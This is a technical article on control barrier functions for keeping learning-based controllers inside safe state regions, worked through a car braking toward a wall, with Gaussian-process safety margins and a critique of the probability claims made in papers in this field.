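# Learning to stay inside a provably safe region: reinforcement learning, Gaussian processes and motion primitives combined with control barrier functions

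## Forward invariance and the barrier condition

A control barrier function is a test on the commands a controller sends to a machine. If every command passes, a machine that starts in a given region of its possible states never leaves that region. Engineers use the test to keep a safe distance between cars, fly quadrotors and place the feet of walking robots. The idea goes back to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s about sets that a moving system cannot leave. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the history from that theorem to the present form, which was developed in the 2010s.

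The test requires an accurate model of how the machine responds to commands and a region that its motors and brakes are strong enough to keep it inside, but engineers often have neither. Research, mostly since 2017, uses machine learning to fill these gaps. A statistical method called Gaussian process regression estimates the unknown part of the model, reinforcement learning finds the controller by trial and error, and human demonstrations or further training provide the region. All of this work relies on the same inequality, which is easiest to understand without the learning.

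### A car and a wall

A car drives straight at a wall. Two numbers describe its situation: the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. Together they form the state, x = (d, v). The controller chooses one number, the acceleration u, which is the input; a negative u means braking. Tyres and brakes set a limit a, so only inputs between −a and a are admissible. Take a = 5 m/s² throughout. The motion obeys

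dd/dt = −v,  dv/dt = u.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on systems that override unsafe commands, uses the same example of a car and a wall. The car's equations are a simple case of control-affine dynamics, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The term f(x) describes how the system changes without input, here (−v, 0), and g(x) describes how the input affects it, here (0, 1). The input enters linearly, which will keep the amount of computation small.

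The car must not hit the wall, so the constraint set consists of the states with d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the wall. No controller can keep the car in this set from every state in it. At 10 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs v²/(2a) = 10 m to stop. If it is 6 m from the wall at that speed, it satisfies the constraint but will still hit the wall at √(100 − 2·5·6) ≈ 6.3 m/s under full braking.

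So a second idea has to join the constraint. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if the system, once inside, never leaves. It is controlled invariant if some controller within the actuator limits can make it forward invariant. As Hobbs and colleagues stress, forward invariance belongs to the machine and its controller together, and the question has no answer until someone names the controller. What the designer can hope for is a controlled-invariant set inside the constraint set, preferably the largest one, which goes by the name of viability kernel. (The phrase "safe set" is a trap for readers of this literature. Hobbs and colleagues keep it for a forward-invariant subset of the constraint set, while many papers apply it to whatever region the designer would like to keep.)

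For the car the largest such set is easy to find. The car can stop in time exactly when d ≥ v²/(2a), so define

h(x) = d − v²/(2a) when v > 0, and h(x) = d when the car stands still or reverses.

The value of h is the gap that would remain between the car and the wall if the car braked as hard as it could from now on. Under full braking h stays constant, because each metre the car travels shortens its remaining braking distance by a metre. Full braking therefore stops the car at or before the wall if h ≥ 0, but the car cannot avoid hitting the wall if h < 0. A function like h, which is zero or positive exactly on the set the system must stay in, is called a barrier function.

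Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, interpret the same formula in a way that extends to more complicated systems. Full braking is a backup policy, a fallback controller that brings the system to a small region already known to be safe, which for the car means standing still. The barrier function is the smallest value the constraint takes along the path the system would follow under the backup policy. This value has a closed form for a car, while for a complicated robot a computer can find it by simulating the backup policy forward from the current state. Simulation is far easier than computing the whole safe set in advance, but a poor backup policy gives a needlessly small set.

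### Why the distance alone will not do

Why not use h = d and skip the braking term? There are two separate reasons, and learned barrier functions can fail on either.

The plainer one is that braking does not change the distance at once. The first derivative of d is −v, and u does not appear in it; only the second derivative, −u, contains the input. The relative degree of a function is the number of times one must differentiate it in time before the input shows up. It is two for d. For the braking-distance function it is one wherever the car is moving towards the wall:

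dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u = −v(1 + u/a).

A condition on the first derivative of d cannot be used to choose between inputs, because at any given moment either every input satisfies it or none does. Ames and colleagues describe a standard fix, the exponential control barrier function, which puts the condition on a higher derivative. For the car, the condition is u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v, where p₁ and p₂ are positive constants chosen by the designer.

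The repair handles relative degree but ignores the limit on braking. With both constants set to 1, a car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s must brake at 8 m/s² to satisfy the condition. The car cannot brake that hard, although it could stop within 10 m. With both constants set to 2, the car may coast at 10 m/s until it is 10 m from the wall. It must then brake fully to stop in time, but the condition requires no braking at that point. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), which gave the method much of its present form, Ames, Xu and colleagues called the design of barrier functions for high relative degree under input limits an open question. Five years later, Chen and colleagues still knew of no general method that guarantees a solution under limited inputs without a controlled-invariant set to start from.

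Actuator limits can also make a constraint of relative degree one impossible to enforce. In 2016, Ames and colleagues used the "half the speedometer" rule for following distance, d ≥ 1.8v in metres and metres per second. The function d − 1.8v has relative degree one, but a car on its boundary and approaching a wall must brake at v/1.8 to stay inside, which is more than 5 m/s² at speeds above 9 m/s. In the paper's simulation, which had no cap on wheel force, the controller kept the following distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration. To address this, the paper adds a second barrier function that includes the force limit. For the related problem of lane keeping, it arrives at the braking-distance formula.

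### The condition and its proof

The barrier condition stops h from falling too fast. In continuous time it is

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

with γ a positive constant. If some admissible input satisfies it at every state where h ≥ 0, then h is a control barrier function. The car passes: full braking gives dh/dt = 0, and −γh is zero or negative throughout the set.

The proof that the condition gives invariance takes three lines. Suppose the inequality holds all along the system's path. Then

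d/dt (e^(γt) h) = e^(γt) (dh/dt + γh) ≥ 0,

so the product e^(γt) h never decreases, and therefore h(t) ≥ e^(−γt) h(0). A system that starts with h(0) ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 for as long as it runs.

Computers act in steps, so the condition becomes h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now), with η above 0 and at most 1. Applying this inequality k times gives h(after k steps) ≥ (1 − η)^k h(0) ≥ 0. *Toward Safety-Aware Informative Motion Planning for Legged Robots* (2021) uses this version for a two-legged robot, whose motion is already divided into strides. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the same guarantee and notes that a smaller η keeps the state further from the boundary. For a machine that moves continuously, the discrete proof covers only the instants at which the computer acts, not the motion between them.

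These proofs are short because they assume a great deal. The derivative in the inequality must match the real machine's, so any error in f or g directly affects the guarantee. An admissible input that satisfies the condition must exist at every moment, and the system must start inside the safe region. Nearly every difficulty in combining barrier functions with learning comes from one of these assumptions.

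In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues allow γh to be replaced by any strictly increasing function α(h) with α(0) = 0. They require the controller to be Lipschitz continuous, so that it does not change too abruptly with the state, and the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. Without the gradient requirement, a check of dh/dt ≥ 0 on the boundary can succeed even when the state is moving out of the set. For example, if h = x³ for a point on a line, dh/dt is zero at x = 0 whatever the point's speed. Under both requirements, and for a closed and bounded set, the barrier condition is also necessary, meaning that if any such controller can keep the state in the set, h satisfies the condition for some choice of α.

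### Letting h fall

The condition allows h, which measures how far the car is from danger, to decrease, but the maximum rate of decrease shrinks as h does. With γ = 0.5 per second, h may fall at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m, at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m, and not at all when it is zero.

Nagumo's theorem sets a weaker condition, requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 only on the boundary. A controller built on that condition alone would let the car keep its speed until the last possible point and then brake hard. Ames and colleagues noted in 2016 that earlier methods of this type produce discontinuous control laws that may chatter back and forth across the boundary.

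A Lyapunov condition, by contrast, is stricter than safety requires. A Lyapunov function is the usual tool for proving that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and must never increase along the system's path, so the system can never cross any of its level sets outwards. For the car, the same requirement would mean dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, or −v(1 + u/a) ≥ 0. The only input that satisfies this is u = −a, so a car one kilometre from the wall would have to brake with full force. The barrier condition only prevents the system from crossing the boundary h = 0 and leaves it free to move inside. The difference also affects how large a region one can certify. In a two-variable example from *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017), the published formulas give the barrier region about 1.6 times the area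 of the best Lyapunov region of the same polynomial degree.

### The safety filter

The condition says which inputs are acceptable. It does not pick one. The usual way to pick is a safety filter, a small optimisation that runs at every step and changes the proposed input as little as possible. Write u_des for the input that the driver or the main controller proposes. The filter solves

minimise (u − u_des)²
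subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −γh(x) and −a ≤ u ≤ a,

where ∇h is the gradient of h, so that the left-hand side of the first constraint is just dh/dt written out. The cost is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves fast enough for real-time control.

Put the car 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with γ = 0.5. Its braking distance is 10 m, so h = 20 − 10 = 10 m. The condition becomes

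−10(1 + u/5) ≥ −5, that is, u ≤ −2.5.

The car must brake by at least 2.5 m/s². If the driver proposes to coast, the filter returns −2.5 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the driver keeps coasting and the filter keeps correcting, integrating the equations puts the car 11.3 m from the wall at 7.3 m/s after one second, and 5.5 m away at 4.3 m/s after two. The braking never exceeds 3 m/s², and the car approaches the wall without reaching it.

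γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 2, the filter lets the same car at 20 m do anything, including accelerate at 5 m/s², but the car will have to brake much harder later. Both settings are safe in theory, but with an imperfect model, braking later leaves less room for error.

In discrete time, with steps of a tenth of a second and η = 0.05, the car at 20 m needs 2.47 m/s² of braking, almost the same as in continuous time. But h(next) contains the square of the next speed, so u now appears squared in the constraint. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that the filter then becomes a quadratically constrained program. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) state more generally that the problem stays convex, and so reliably solvable, if h(next) is a concave function of the input. The car meets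 that requirement, but a robot with nonlinear dynamics may not.

Filters are attractive for learning because they do not depend on where u_des comes from. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. That system switches to a fixed recovery manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, but it also separates the safety override from whatever flies the aircraft. Engineers verify the override once and need not repeat the work when the pilot, or the neural network in the pilot's place, changes.

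The 2016 proof that the filter's output varies smoothly enough applies to a program without input limits, and Ames and colleagues state that the property is not assured when limits are added.

### When no input passes

In the earlier example of the car 6 m from the wall at 10 m/s, h = −4 m, and the condition requires h to rise at 2 m/s or more. Even full braking can only hold h constant, so the quadratic program has no solution. The software may then return nothing usable when braking is most urgent.

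The common fix is slack, an amount ε ≥ 0 by which the filter may break the barrier condition, at a price:

minimise (u − u_des)² + λε
subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh − ε, ε ≥ 0 and −a ≤ u ≤ a.

For the car that can no longer stop in time, a large enough λ gives full braking and a slack of ε = 2 m/s. This command is sensible, but the car still hits the wall. Although slack keeps the software running, the invariance proof does not apply to any step that uses it.

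How the slack is penalized also matters. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a linear penalty with a large enough weight is exact in convex problems, which means that the filter uses slack only when no available input satisfies the barrier condition. For a coasting driver at 20 m, any weight λ above 2.5 suffices. A purely quadratic penalty lacks this property. With the objective u² + ε², the filter brakes at 2 m/s² even though the barrier condition requires 2.5 m/s² and the brakes can deliver it. The phrase "safety constraints with slack" in a paper could refer to either penalty. In both of their papers, Ames and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the barrier condition hard and putting the slack on the condition that steers the system to its goal.

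Their 2019 overview also shows that a system which noise has pushed slightly outside the set will return to it, provided the barrier condition can be satisfied outside the set as well. The car does not meet this requirement at h = −4, where no admissible input can make h rise. When a barrier function describes the largest set in which the actuators can keep the system, they cannot bring it back once it is even slightly outside.

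### Learning the dynamics, the controller or the set

The filter uses the dynamics f and g, the proposed input u_des and the barrier function h, any of which the designer may not know. Data can help with each, and mistakes in them have very different consequences.

The first source of error is the dynamics. Suppose the road slopes down to the wall and gravity adds 1 m/s² that the designer left out. Full braking then slows the car by only 4 m/s², and stopping from 10 m/s takes 12.5 m. For a car 11 m away at that speed, the filter computes h = 1 m, but the car hits the wall at 3.5 m/s even under full braking. The designer's equations are the nominal model. The difference between them and the true dynamics, here the missing 1 m/s², is the residual, which a learner should estimate. The error makes the derivative in the barrier condition wrong. It also makes the set itself wrong, since h contains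 a braking limit that no longer holds.

Gaussian process regression is the most common tool for the residual in this field, because it returns an error estimate with every prediction. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that states how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other. Each measurement of the residual is the observed acceleration minus the one that the nominal model predicts. Given measurements y with noise variance σₙ², the prediction at a new point x has

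mean k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*,

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points and k* those between the new point and the measured ones. Say the car measures a residual of 1 m/s² once, 30 m from the wall, with a noise of 0.1. Let the user assume a typical size of 1 m/s² and a bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 10 m. At 30 m the prediction is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At 20 m it is 0.60 with 0.80. At the wall it is 0.01 with 1.0, which is to say that the method has fallen back on its starting assumption and reports that it knows nothing there. A filter can tighten the barrier condition by a multiple of this standard deviation, as Wang and colleagues do. The weak point is the kernel. Schoellig and colleagues fit a bumpy terrain profile with badly chosen kernel settings and get predictions that are wrong and overconfident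 at once. The cost of fitting also grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state, applies an input and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to inputs, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward, E[r₀ + ρr₁ + ρ²r₂ + …], where a discount factor ρ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, present this objective alongside the barrier condition, with the sign of h reversed so that h ≤ 0 is the safe side. Some learners build a model of the machine and plan with it. Others learn from experience alone, which takes more data. All of them have to explore by trying inputs that do not currently look best, in case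 they turn out better. A learner rewarded for parking quickly and close to the wall will hit it while finding out how late it can brake. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, name this danger as a main obstacle to training on real robots, along with the mismatch between simulators and the world. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic". A sound filter keeps the car off the wall even without such guarantees, though a bad policy still wastes time and needs more correction. Cheng and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with such a filter in 2019.

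For the car, h took one line of school physics, but for most machines nobody can write it down. The standard exact method solves a partial differential equation on a grid over the state space, and Chen and colleagues put its practical limit at about four state variables. Researchers therefore learn h from labelled examples of good and bad states, from a value function produced by reinforcement learning, or, as Saveriano and Lee did in 2019, from human demonstrations of where a robot's motion may go. Training yields only a candidate, which can be wrong in the same way as h = d: it may separate acceptable states from crashes perfectly and still enclose states from which a crash is certain. The region can be called a certified set only once someone has proved that the system stays inside it, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Schoellig and colleagues describe a software package,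 CBFkit, that fits a neural network h to labelled data and leaves the user to check separately whether the result is valid.

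## Turning a Gaussian process model into a safety margin

On the sloping road, the nominal model left out a pull of 1 m/s², and the filter let the car hit the wall. A Gaussian process can estimate such a residual from data, but the estimate has an error of its own, which the barrier condition must allow for. The usual first step is to give the unknown part of the dynamics its own term:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x).

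Here f and g form the nominal model and d(x) is the residual. (Plain d is still the car's distance to the wall.) Wang and colleagues use this form for a quadrotor. It assumes that the residual depends only on the state, not the input, which is a serious restriction.

### Measuring what the model leaves out

No sensor measures d(x) directly, so engineers estimate it by subtracting the predicted rate of change, f(x) + g(x)u, from the measured one. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The model predicts a final speed of 9.70 m/s, but the speedometer shows 9.73. The measured acceleration is therefore −2.7 m/s² instead of −3, which leaves a residual of 0.3 m/s² towards the wall. Dividing the change in speed by such a short time magnifies sensor noise. If each speed reading is typically off by 0.01 m/s, the residual is off by about 0.14 m/s², nearly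 half its value.

The regression formulas given earlier use these measurements to compute a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at any state x. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The weights account for how similar the measured states are to one another, so ten readings from the same spot do not count as ten readings from different places.

For fixed kernel settings, the standard deviation depends on where the car has measured and not on what it found there, because the measured values do not appear in the formula for the variance. A surprising measurement therefore widens the margin only if someone refits the kernel. In the earlier example, one reading of 1 m/s² at 30 m from the wall left a standard deviation of 0.80 at 20 m. A reading of 5 m/s² would leave the same 0.80, although it would suggest that the user had badly misjudged the typical size of the residual.

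### The tightened barrier condition

With the residual included, the rate of change of h is

dh/dt = ∂h/∂x·(f + gu) + ∂h/∂x·d(x).

Suppose each component of d(x) lies within k standard deviations of its mean, where k is a number the designer picks. The filter has to work for the worst residual in that range. Where h increases with a state variable, the worst case is the lower end of the range, and where h decreases it is the upper end. Either way, the loss relative to the mean is k times the standard deviation times the size of the gradient. The barrier condition becomes

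∂h/∂x·(f + gu + m) − k|∂h/∂x|σ ≥ −γh,

where |∂h/∂x|σ adds up the components. The mean is a correction and can go either way, since a headwind would make the filter more permissive. The margin k|∂h/∂x|σ only ever makes it stricter. Neither term contains u, so the filter remains a quadratic program. Wang and colleagues pair k = 2 with 95.5% confidence and k = 3 with 99.7%, though whether those figures hold for a whole run is a separate matter.

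Return to the car 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with γ = 0.5 and the original h = d − v²/(2a). An unknown push w acts towards the wall, and the Gaussian process puts it at 0.3 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gradient of h with respect to speed is −v/a = −2. The mean therefore contributes −2 · 0.3 = −0.6 to dh/dt, and with k = 2 the margin takes away another 2 · 2 · 0.2 = 0.8. The condition reads

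−10 − 2u − 0.6 − 0.8 ≥ −5, that is, u ≤ −3.2.

Without the push, the filter required 2.5 m/s² of braking. It now requires 3.2, which is 2.5 plus the worst push of 0.7.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses the same correction in discrete time. It restricts h to the form pᵀx + q, whose gradient is the constant vector p. The margin is then k|p|σ, and the constraint stays linear in the input. The braking-distance function does not fit this form because it contains v², so a designer who uses the paper's filter for the car has to replace the function's curved boundary with straight lines.

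### The barrier function has to change too

The old h is no longer a control barrier function under the tightened condition, because the brakes cannot satisfy that condition everywhere in the old safe region. A car exactly on the old boundary, 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, now needs 5.7 m/s² of braking, but its brakes deliver only 5 m/s². At this speed, the filter has a solution only if h is at least 2.8 m.

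In the worst case, the push uses up 0.7 m/s² of the brakes' capacity and leaves 4.3 m/s². The stopping distance from 10 m/s grows from 10 m to 100/(2 · 4.3) = 11.6 m, and the barrier function becomes h = d − v²/8.6. Full braking keeps h from decreasing for any push up to 0.7 m/s². If more data cut the standard deviation to 0.05 m/s², the worst-case push is 0.4 m/s², which leaves 4.6 m/s² of braking and shortens the stopping distance to 10.9 m. The certified set grows even though the car is the same. With perfect knowledge, the stopping distance would still be 10.6 m, because a push of 0.3 m/s² reduces the braking. If the push is the same everywhere and the readings are independent, cutting the standard deviation to a quarter takes about sixteen times as many readings.

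This calculation used one worst-case push for the whole stop. If the uncertainty varies from place to place, the stopping distance depends on every state the car passes through while stopping, including states near the wall that have no measurements. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, avoid this difficulty by using the region's largest standard deviation everywhere. They search for the barrier function after the learning, instead of taking it from the nominal model.

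They assume that f is entirely unknown, that g is known and that the actuator offers a finite list of inputs. The user chooses a polynomial with free coefficients. A solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the safety conditions at a finite set of sample states, and a second query looks for any other state where they fail. If it finds one, that state is added to the sample and the search starts again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the polynomial is valid under the actuator limits for every residual within the error bound. The car example lacked this check until someone recomputed the stopping distance by hand. However, the loop may never finish, and the condition is stricter than the barrier condition because some input must keep the system from moving any closer to danger at every state in the region, even far from the boundary.

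Their test case is a model of a jet engine with two state variables and nine possible inputs. With 35 noisy samples, the largest standard deviation was 0.036. They chose an error bound of 0.05 for each component and estimated by simulation that it holds across the region with probability at least 0.9839, which they also give as the probability of safety. But the polynomial printed in the paper does not meet the paper's conditions. At the state (0, −0.32), on the edge of the starting region, its value changes in the wrong direction under every input, and at the corner (−1, −2.5) of the unsafe region it has the sign reserved for safe states. The cause may be a misprint, but with these coefficients the example illustrates the procedure without certifying that the engine is safe.

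### When the effect of the input is unknown

Unlike a push, a wrong mass causes an error that depends on the control input. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, simulate a car that weighs 3,300 kg while its nominal model assumes 1,650 kg, so each newton of braking force has half the expected effect. The error is in g, and the residual is small when the car coasts and large when it brakes hard. A Gaussian process fitted over states alone can only average the different residuals observed at the same state.

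Castañeda and colleagues therefore include the input in the regression. They also learn only one number, the error in the predicted dh/dt, however many state variables the machine has. They measure it by taking the change in h over a short interval, dividing by the length of the interval and subtracting the nominal prediction. Because the dynamics are control-affine, this error has the form Δ₀(x) + Δ₁(x)u. Their kernel has the same structure. For a single input it is

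k₀(x, x′) + u k₁(x, x′) u′,

with one ordinary kernel for each unknown function. The predicted mean is then linear in u apart from a constant, and the variance is quadratic in u. The margin is k times the square root of that quadratic, so it grows with the input. A constraint of this shape turns the filter into a second-order cone program, which is still convex and still fast. On a laptop it took 7.4 milliseconds per step on average.

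The change is easy to see in the car. Let the brakes deliver c times the commanded braking b, where c has mean 1 and standard deviation s, and keep the uncertain push from before. If the two errors are independent, the car at 20 m and 10 m/s must satisfy

b − 0.3 − 2√(0.2² + s²b²) ≥ 2.5.

With s = 0.1, the filter commands 3.6 m/s² of braking. With s = 0.3, it would need 7.0 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. With s = 0.5 or more, there is no solution, even with brakes of unlimited strength. Each extra 1 m/s² of commanded braking adds 1 m/s² to the expected deceleration but eventually adds 2s m/s² to the margin, so at these values of s braking harder does not help.

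When g is known, the definition of a control barrier function guarantees that the original quadratic program has a solution, but the cone program can have no solution in regions with little data.

### Conditions for a solution

The main result of the 2021 paper is an exact test for when the cone program has a solution. Its central quantity is the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix

k²Σ − ŵᵀŵ,

where ŵ is the estimated effect of the inputs on dh/dt and Σ is the covariance of that estimate. If λ is negative, there is a direction in the space of inputs along which the expected effect grows faster than the margin. A large enough input in that direction satisfies the condition. With only one input the matrix is a single number, and the test asks whether the estimated effect exceeds k standard deviations. For the car this means 2s < 1. A computer can check the sign of λ before it attempts the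 optimisation.

If λ is positive, the filter may still have solutions, but only where the system is safe enough to need little or no help from the input. For example, with s = 0.6, the original h and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter has a solution when the car is at least 32 m from the wall but none when it is closer, although a car with these brakes normally stops within 10 to 12 m. The problem therefore appears only once the car is close to the wall, when no braking command satisfies the filter's constraint. Castañeda and colleagues also give a quicker test that can only rule solutions out. It combines the predicted value of dh/dt + γh at zero input and the estimated effect of each input into one vector. If the length of this vector, measured against its own covariance, is less than k, the filter has no solution.

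None of these tests limits how large the input can be. The car with s = 0.3 passes because 2 · 0.3 is less than 1, but it would need to brake at 7.0 m/s², and its brakes deliver only 5. For real actuators, a designer has to add the input limits to the program and check again.

In the cruise-control simulation, a car with a target speed of 24 m/s follows another driving at 14 m/s and must keep a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed. With the nominal model, the filter broke this rule after about seven seconds. Castañeda and colleagues fitted a first Gaussian process to the data from that run and drove again, stopping whenever the cone program had no solution, then added the new data and repeated. After seven runs and 189 data points, the car completed the whole drive, performing almost as well as with a filter that used the true model. Encouragingly, in the intermediate runs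 the program always became unsolvable before the car broke the rule. But a simulation can stop when that happens, while a car on the road still has to send a command to its brakes. The first batch of data also came from a run that broke the rule.

### Testing the brakes before they are needed

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, use the same eigenvalue to decide when to collect data. While λ is clearly negative, the ordinary filter runs. When λ rises to a threshold just below zero, the controller applies an input in the best-understood safe direction, measures the response and adds it to the data. For a car, that means occasionally tapping the brakes while the road ahead is still clear. A second rule adds measurements at regular intervals to improve performance.

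In the first simulation, a car that started with no data kept its distance by using taps, while the same controller failed with only the regular measurements. The car without taps collected data about accelerating as it sped up, and when it needed to brake, the cone program had no solution. A third car began with a suitable data set and never had to tap. In a second simulation, a vehicle with four state variables steered around a round obstacle. It moved twice as fast as its nominal model predicted, turned one and a half times as sharply, and was subject to drag and a slope that the model left out. The nominal filter let it cross the boundary, while the learning controller kept it outside by steering away and slowing down whenever λ reached the threshold.

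For this procedure, Castañeda and colleagues prove forward invariance with a chosen probability, even in regions without earlier data. They assume that λ is negative at the start, which requires a decent nominal model or a few initial measurements. The input must also affect dh/dt at every state. The braking-distance function does not meet this requirement when the car is stationary, because its gradient with respect to speed is then zero. The guarantee holds for as long as the controlled motion exists and is unique, but they prove only that this time is longer than zero.

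The strongest assumption is that h is already a valid control barrier function for the true machine. Castañeda and colleagues design h from the nominal model and argue that this assumption is reasonable for a broad class of systems. The pushed car shows where their argument depends on unlimited inputs. The car must brake at 5.7 m/s² on the boundary, so the old h would remain valid if braking were unlimited but is invalid when the brakes are limited to 5 m/s². In that case h has to be rebuilt, because more data about the dynamics will not make it valid.

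### The cost of many measurements

The computation time of Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of measurements N, because the method inverts the N × N matrix K of kernel values. Doubling the data therefore takes eight times as long. This is no obstacle for 189 points, but a robot that records 50 measurements per second has 10,000 in less than four minutes.

Cheng and colleagues keep only the latest batch of about 1,000 points. Castañeda and colleagues update the inverse as each point arrives, which takes time proportional to N² per point and still grows without limit. Wang and colleagues use a different recursive scheme. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, replace the Gaussian process with a model of the residual built from 100 random features, which are sines and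 cosines of randomly weighted combinations of the state variables. Sums of such features can approximate what a Gaussian process would predict. Each input multiplies its own set of features, and one more set describes the part that does not depend on the input. The predicted residual is therefore linear in u apart from a constant, and errors in g cause no special difficulty. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, fits the model. The matrix to invert is 100 × 100 however long the robot has been running.

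The approximation tends to understate its uncertainty, so Zhou and colleagues instead set the margin from past errors, using adaptive conformal prediction. At each step they compare the predicted value of h(next) − (1 − η)h(now) with the actual value and record the difference. The margin is a high quantile of these differences, chosen to target a failure rate of 2%. Each time the error exceeds the margin, the method moves to a higher quantile, and otherwise it moves slowly back. The margin does not depend on u, so the filter no longer has a cone constraint.

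They tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor. The cart's model had the wrong masses and pole length, and the constraint set limited position and speed. The quadrotor's model assumed a mass of 0.8 instead of 1.0 and ignored the wind, and the constraint set limited height and vertical speed. A run counted as safe only if h stayed positive throughout every training episode.

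| Method (100 runs each) | Cart: safe runs | Cart: mean lowest h | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: mean lowest h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier learner without a filter | 0% | −1.69 | 0% | −0.26 |
| Learned model and filter, no margin | 19% | −0.013 | 0% | −0.029 |
| Learned model, filter and margin | 100% | 0.042 | 98% | 0.01 |

The filter almost works without a margin. A lowest h of −0.013 means that a cart at rest is less than 2 cm beyond its limit of 2.5 m. The learned model therefore accounts for most of the filter's success, and the margin covers the last few centimetres. The apparent match between the quadrotor's 98% and the 2% target is misleading, because the target applies to single steps and the table counts whole runs.

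The filter took about 0.4 milliseconds to solve in both tests. Random features that ignore the control-affine structure require a general nonlinear solver, which took 2.5 milliseconds for the cart and 3.3 for the quadrotor. Zhou and colleagues did not time an exact Gaussian process, so the speedup over its cubic computation time is inferred from the matrix sizes rather than measured. They plan to test the method on physical robots next.

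A constant margin also discards information from the Gaussian process, because it is the same in well-explored states as in new ones and the same for light braking as for an emergency stop. Suppose the brakes deliver only 80% of the deceleration the model predicts and the learner has not yet corrected for this. The error is 0.2 m/s² when the predicted deceleration is 1 m/s² and 1.0 m/s² when it is 5 m/s². If the car has only braked gently, its margin will be based on the small errors, and the same margin will apply in its first emergency stop. In that situation, the cone program of Castañeda and colleagues would require a larger margin or have no solution. Either outcome is inconvenient but indicates that data are missing.

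## What the stated probability of safety covers

At k = 2, the margin covers the true residual with about 95% confidence. Wang et al. and Cheng et al. conclude that the system stays inside its safe region with the same probability. Jagtap et al. objected in 2020 that these results "lack a formal guarantee on the obtained control strategies".

### From one state to a whole run

Cheng and colleagues infer from two premises that the safe region is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ. The first is that, at any given state, the residual lies within k standard deviations of its mean with probability 1 − δ. The second is that the filter can satisfy the tightened barrier condition without slack at every state in the region. The second premise can be false when the brakes are weak, as the pushed car showed. Even with unlimited braking, the conclusion does not follow, because the probability in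 the first premise applies to one state at a time and the controller visits many.

The same "95%" can stand for three different claims:

- A pointwise bound holds at one state chosen in advance: for each x, |d(x) − m(x)| ≤ kσ(x) with probability 1 − δ.
- A uniform bound holds everywhere at once: with probability 1 − δ, the inequality is true for every x.
- An any-time bound also survives learning: with probability 1 − δ, the inequality is true for every x after every new measurement.

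The 95% probability at k = 2 standard deviations applies to the model's prediction at a single point, not to all points at once. Cheng and colleagues refit their model between rounds of training, so they would need an any-time bound, which holds across all rounds together.

Suppose the car drives for 20 seconds and the filter acts ten times a second, which makes 200 steps. The union bound limits the chance that anything goes wrong to the sum of the separate chances. At 5% per step the sum is 10, which is no limit at all, since no probability exceeds 1. At k = 3 the risk is 0.27% per step and the sum is 0.54, so the guarantee for the run is only 46%. To get 95% for the whole run, each step may contribute 0.025%, which takes a k of about 3.7. (Only errors towards the wall are dangerous. Counting those alone brings k down to 3.5.)

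The errors at successive steps are correlated, because the residual is a fixed function of the state. At 10 m/s the car moves one metre between steps, and a kernel with a length scale of 10 m implies that the residuals at two such places are almost equal. In the extreme case the residual is the same everywhere, so the same error recurs at every step. A 95% margin then holds for the entire run with probability 95% and otherwise fails at every step. If the errors were independent, only one run in about 28,500 would stay within the margin throughout. The actual probability that the margin holds for a whole run can lie anywhere between these extremes, depending on the kernel and the path.

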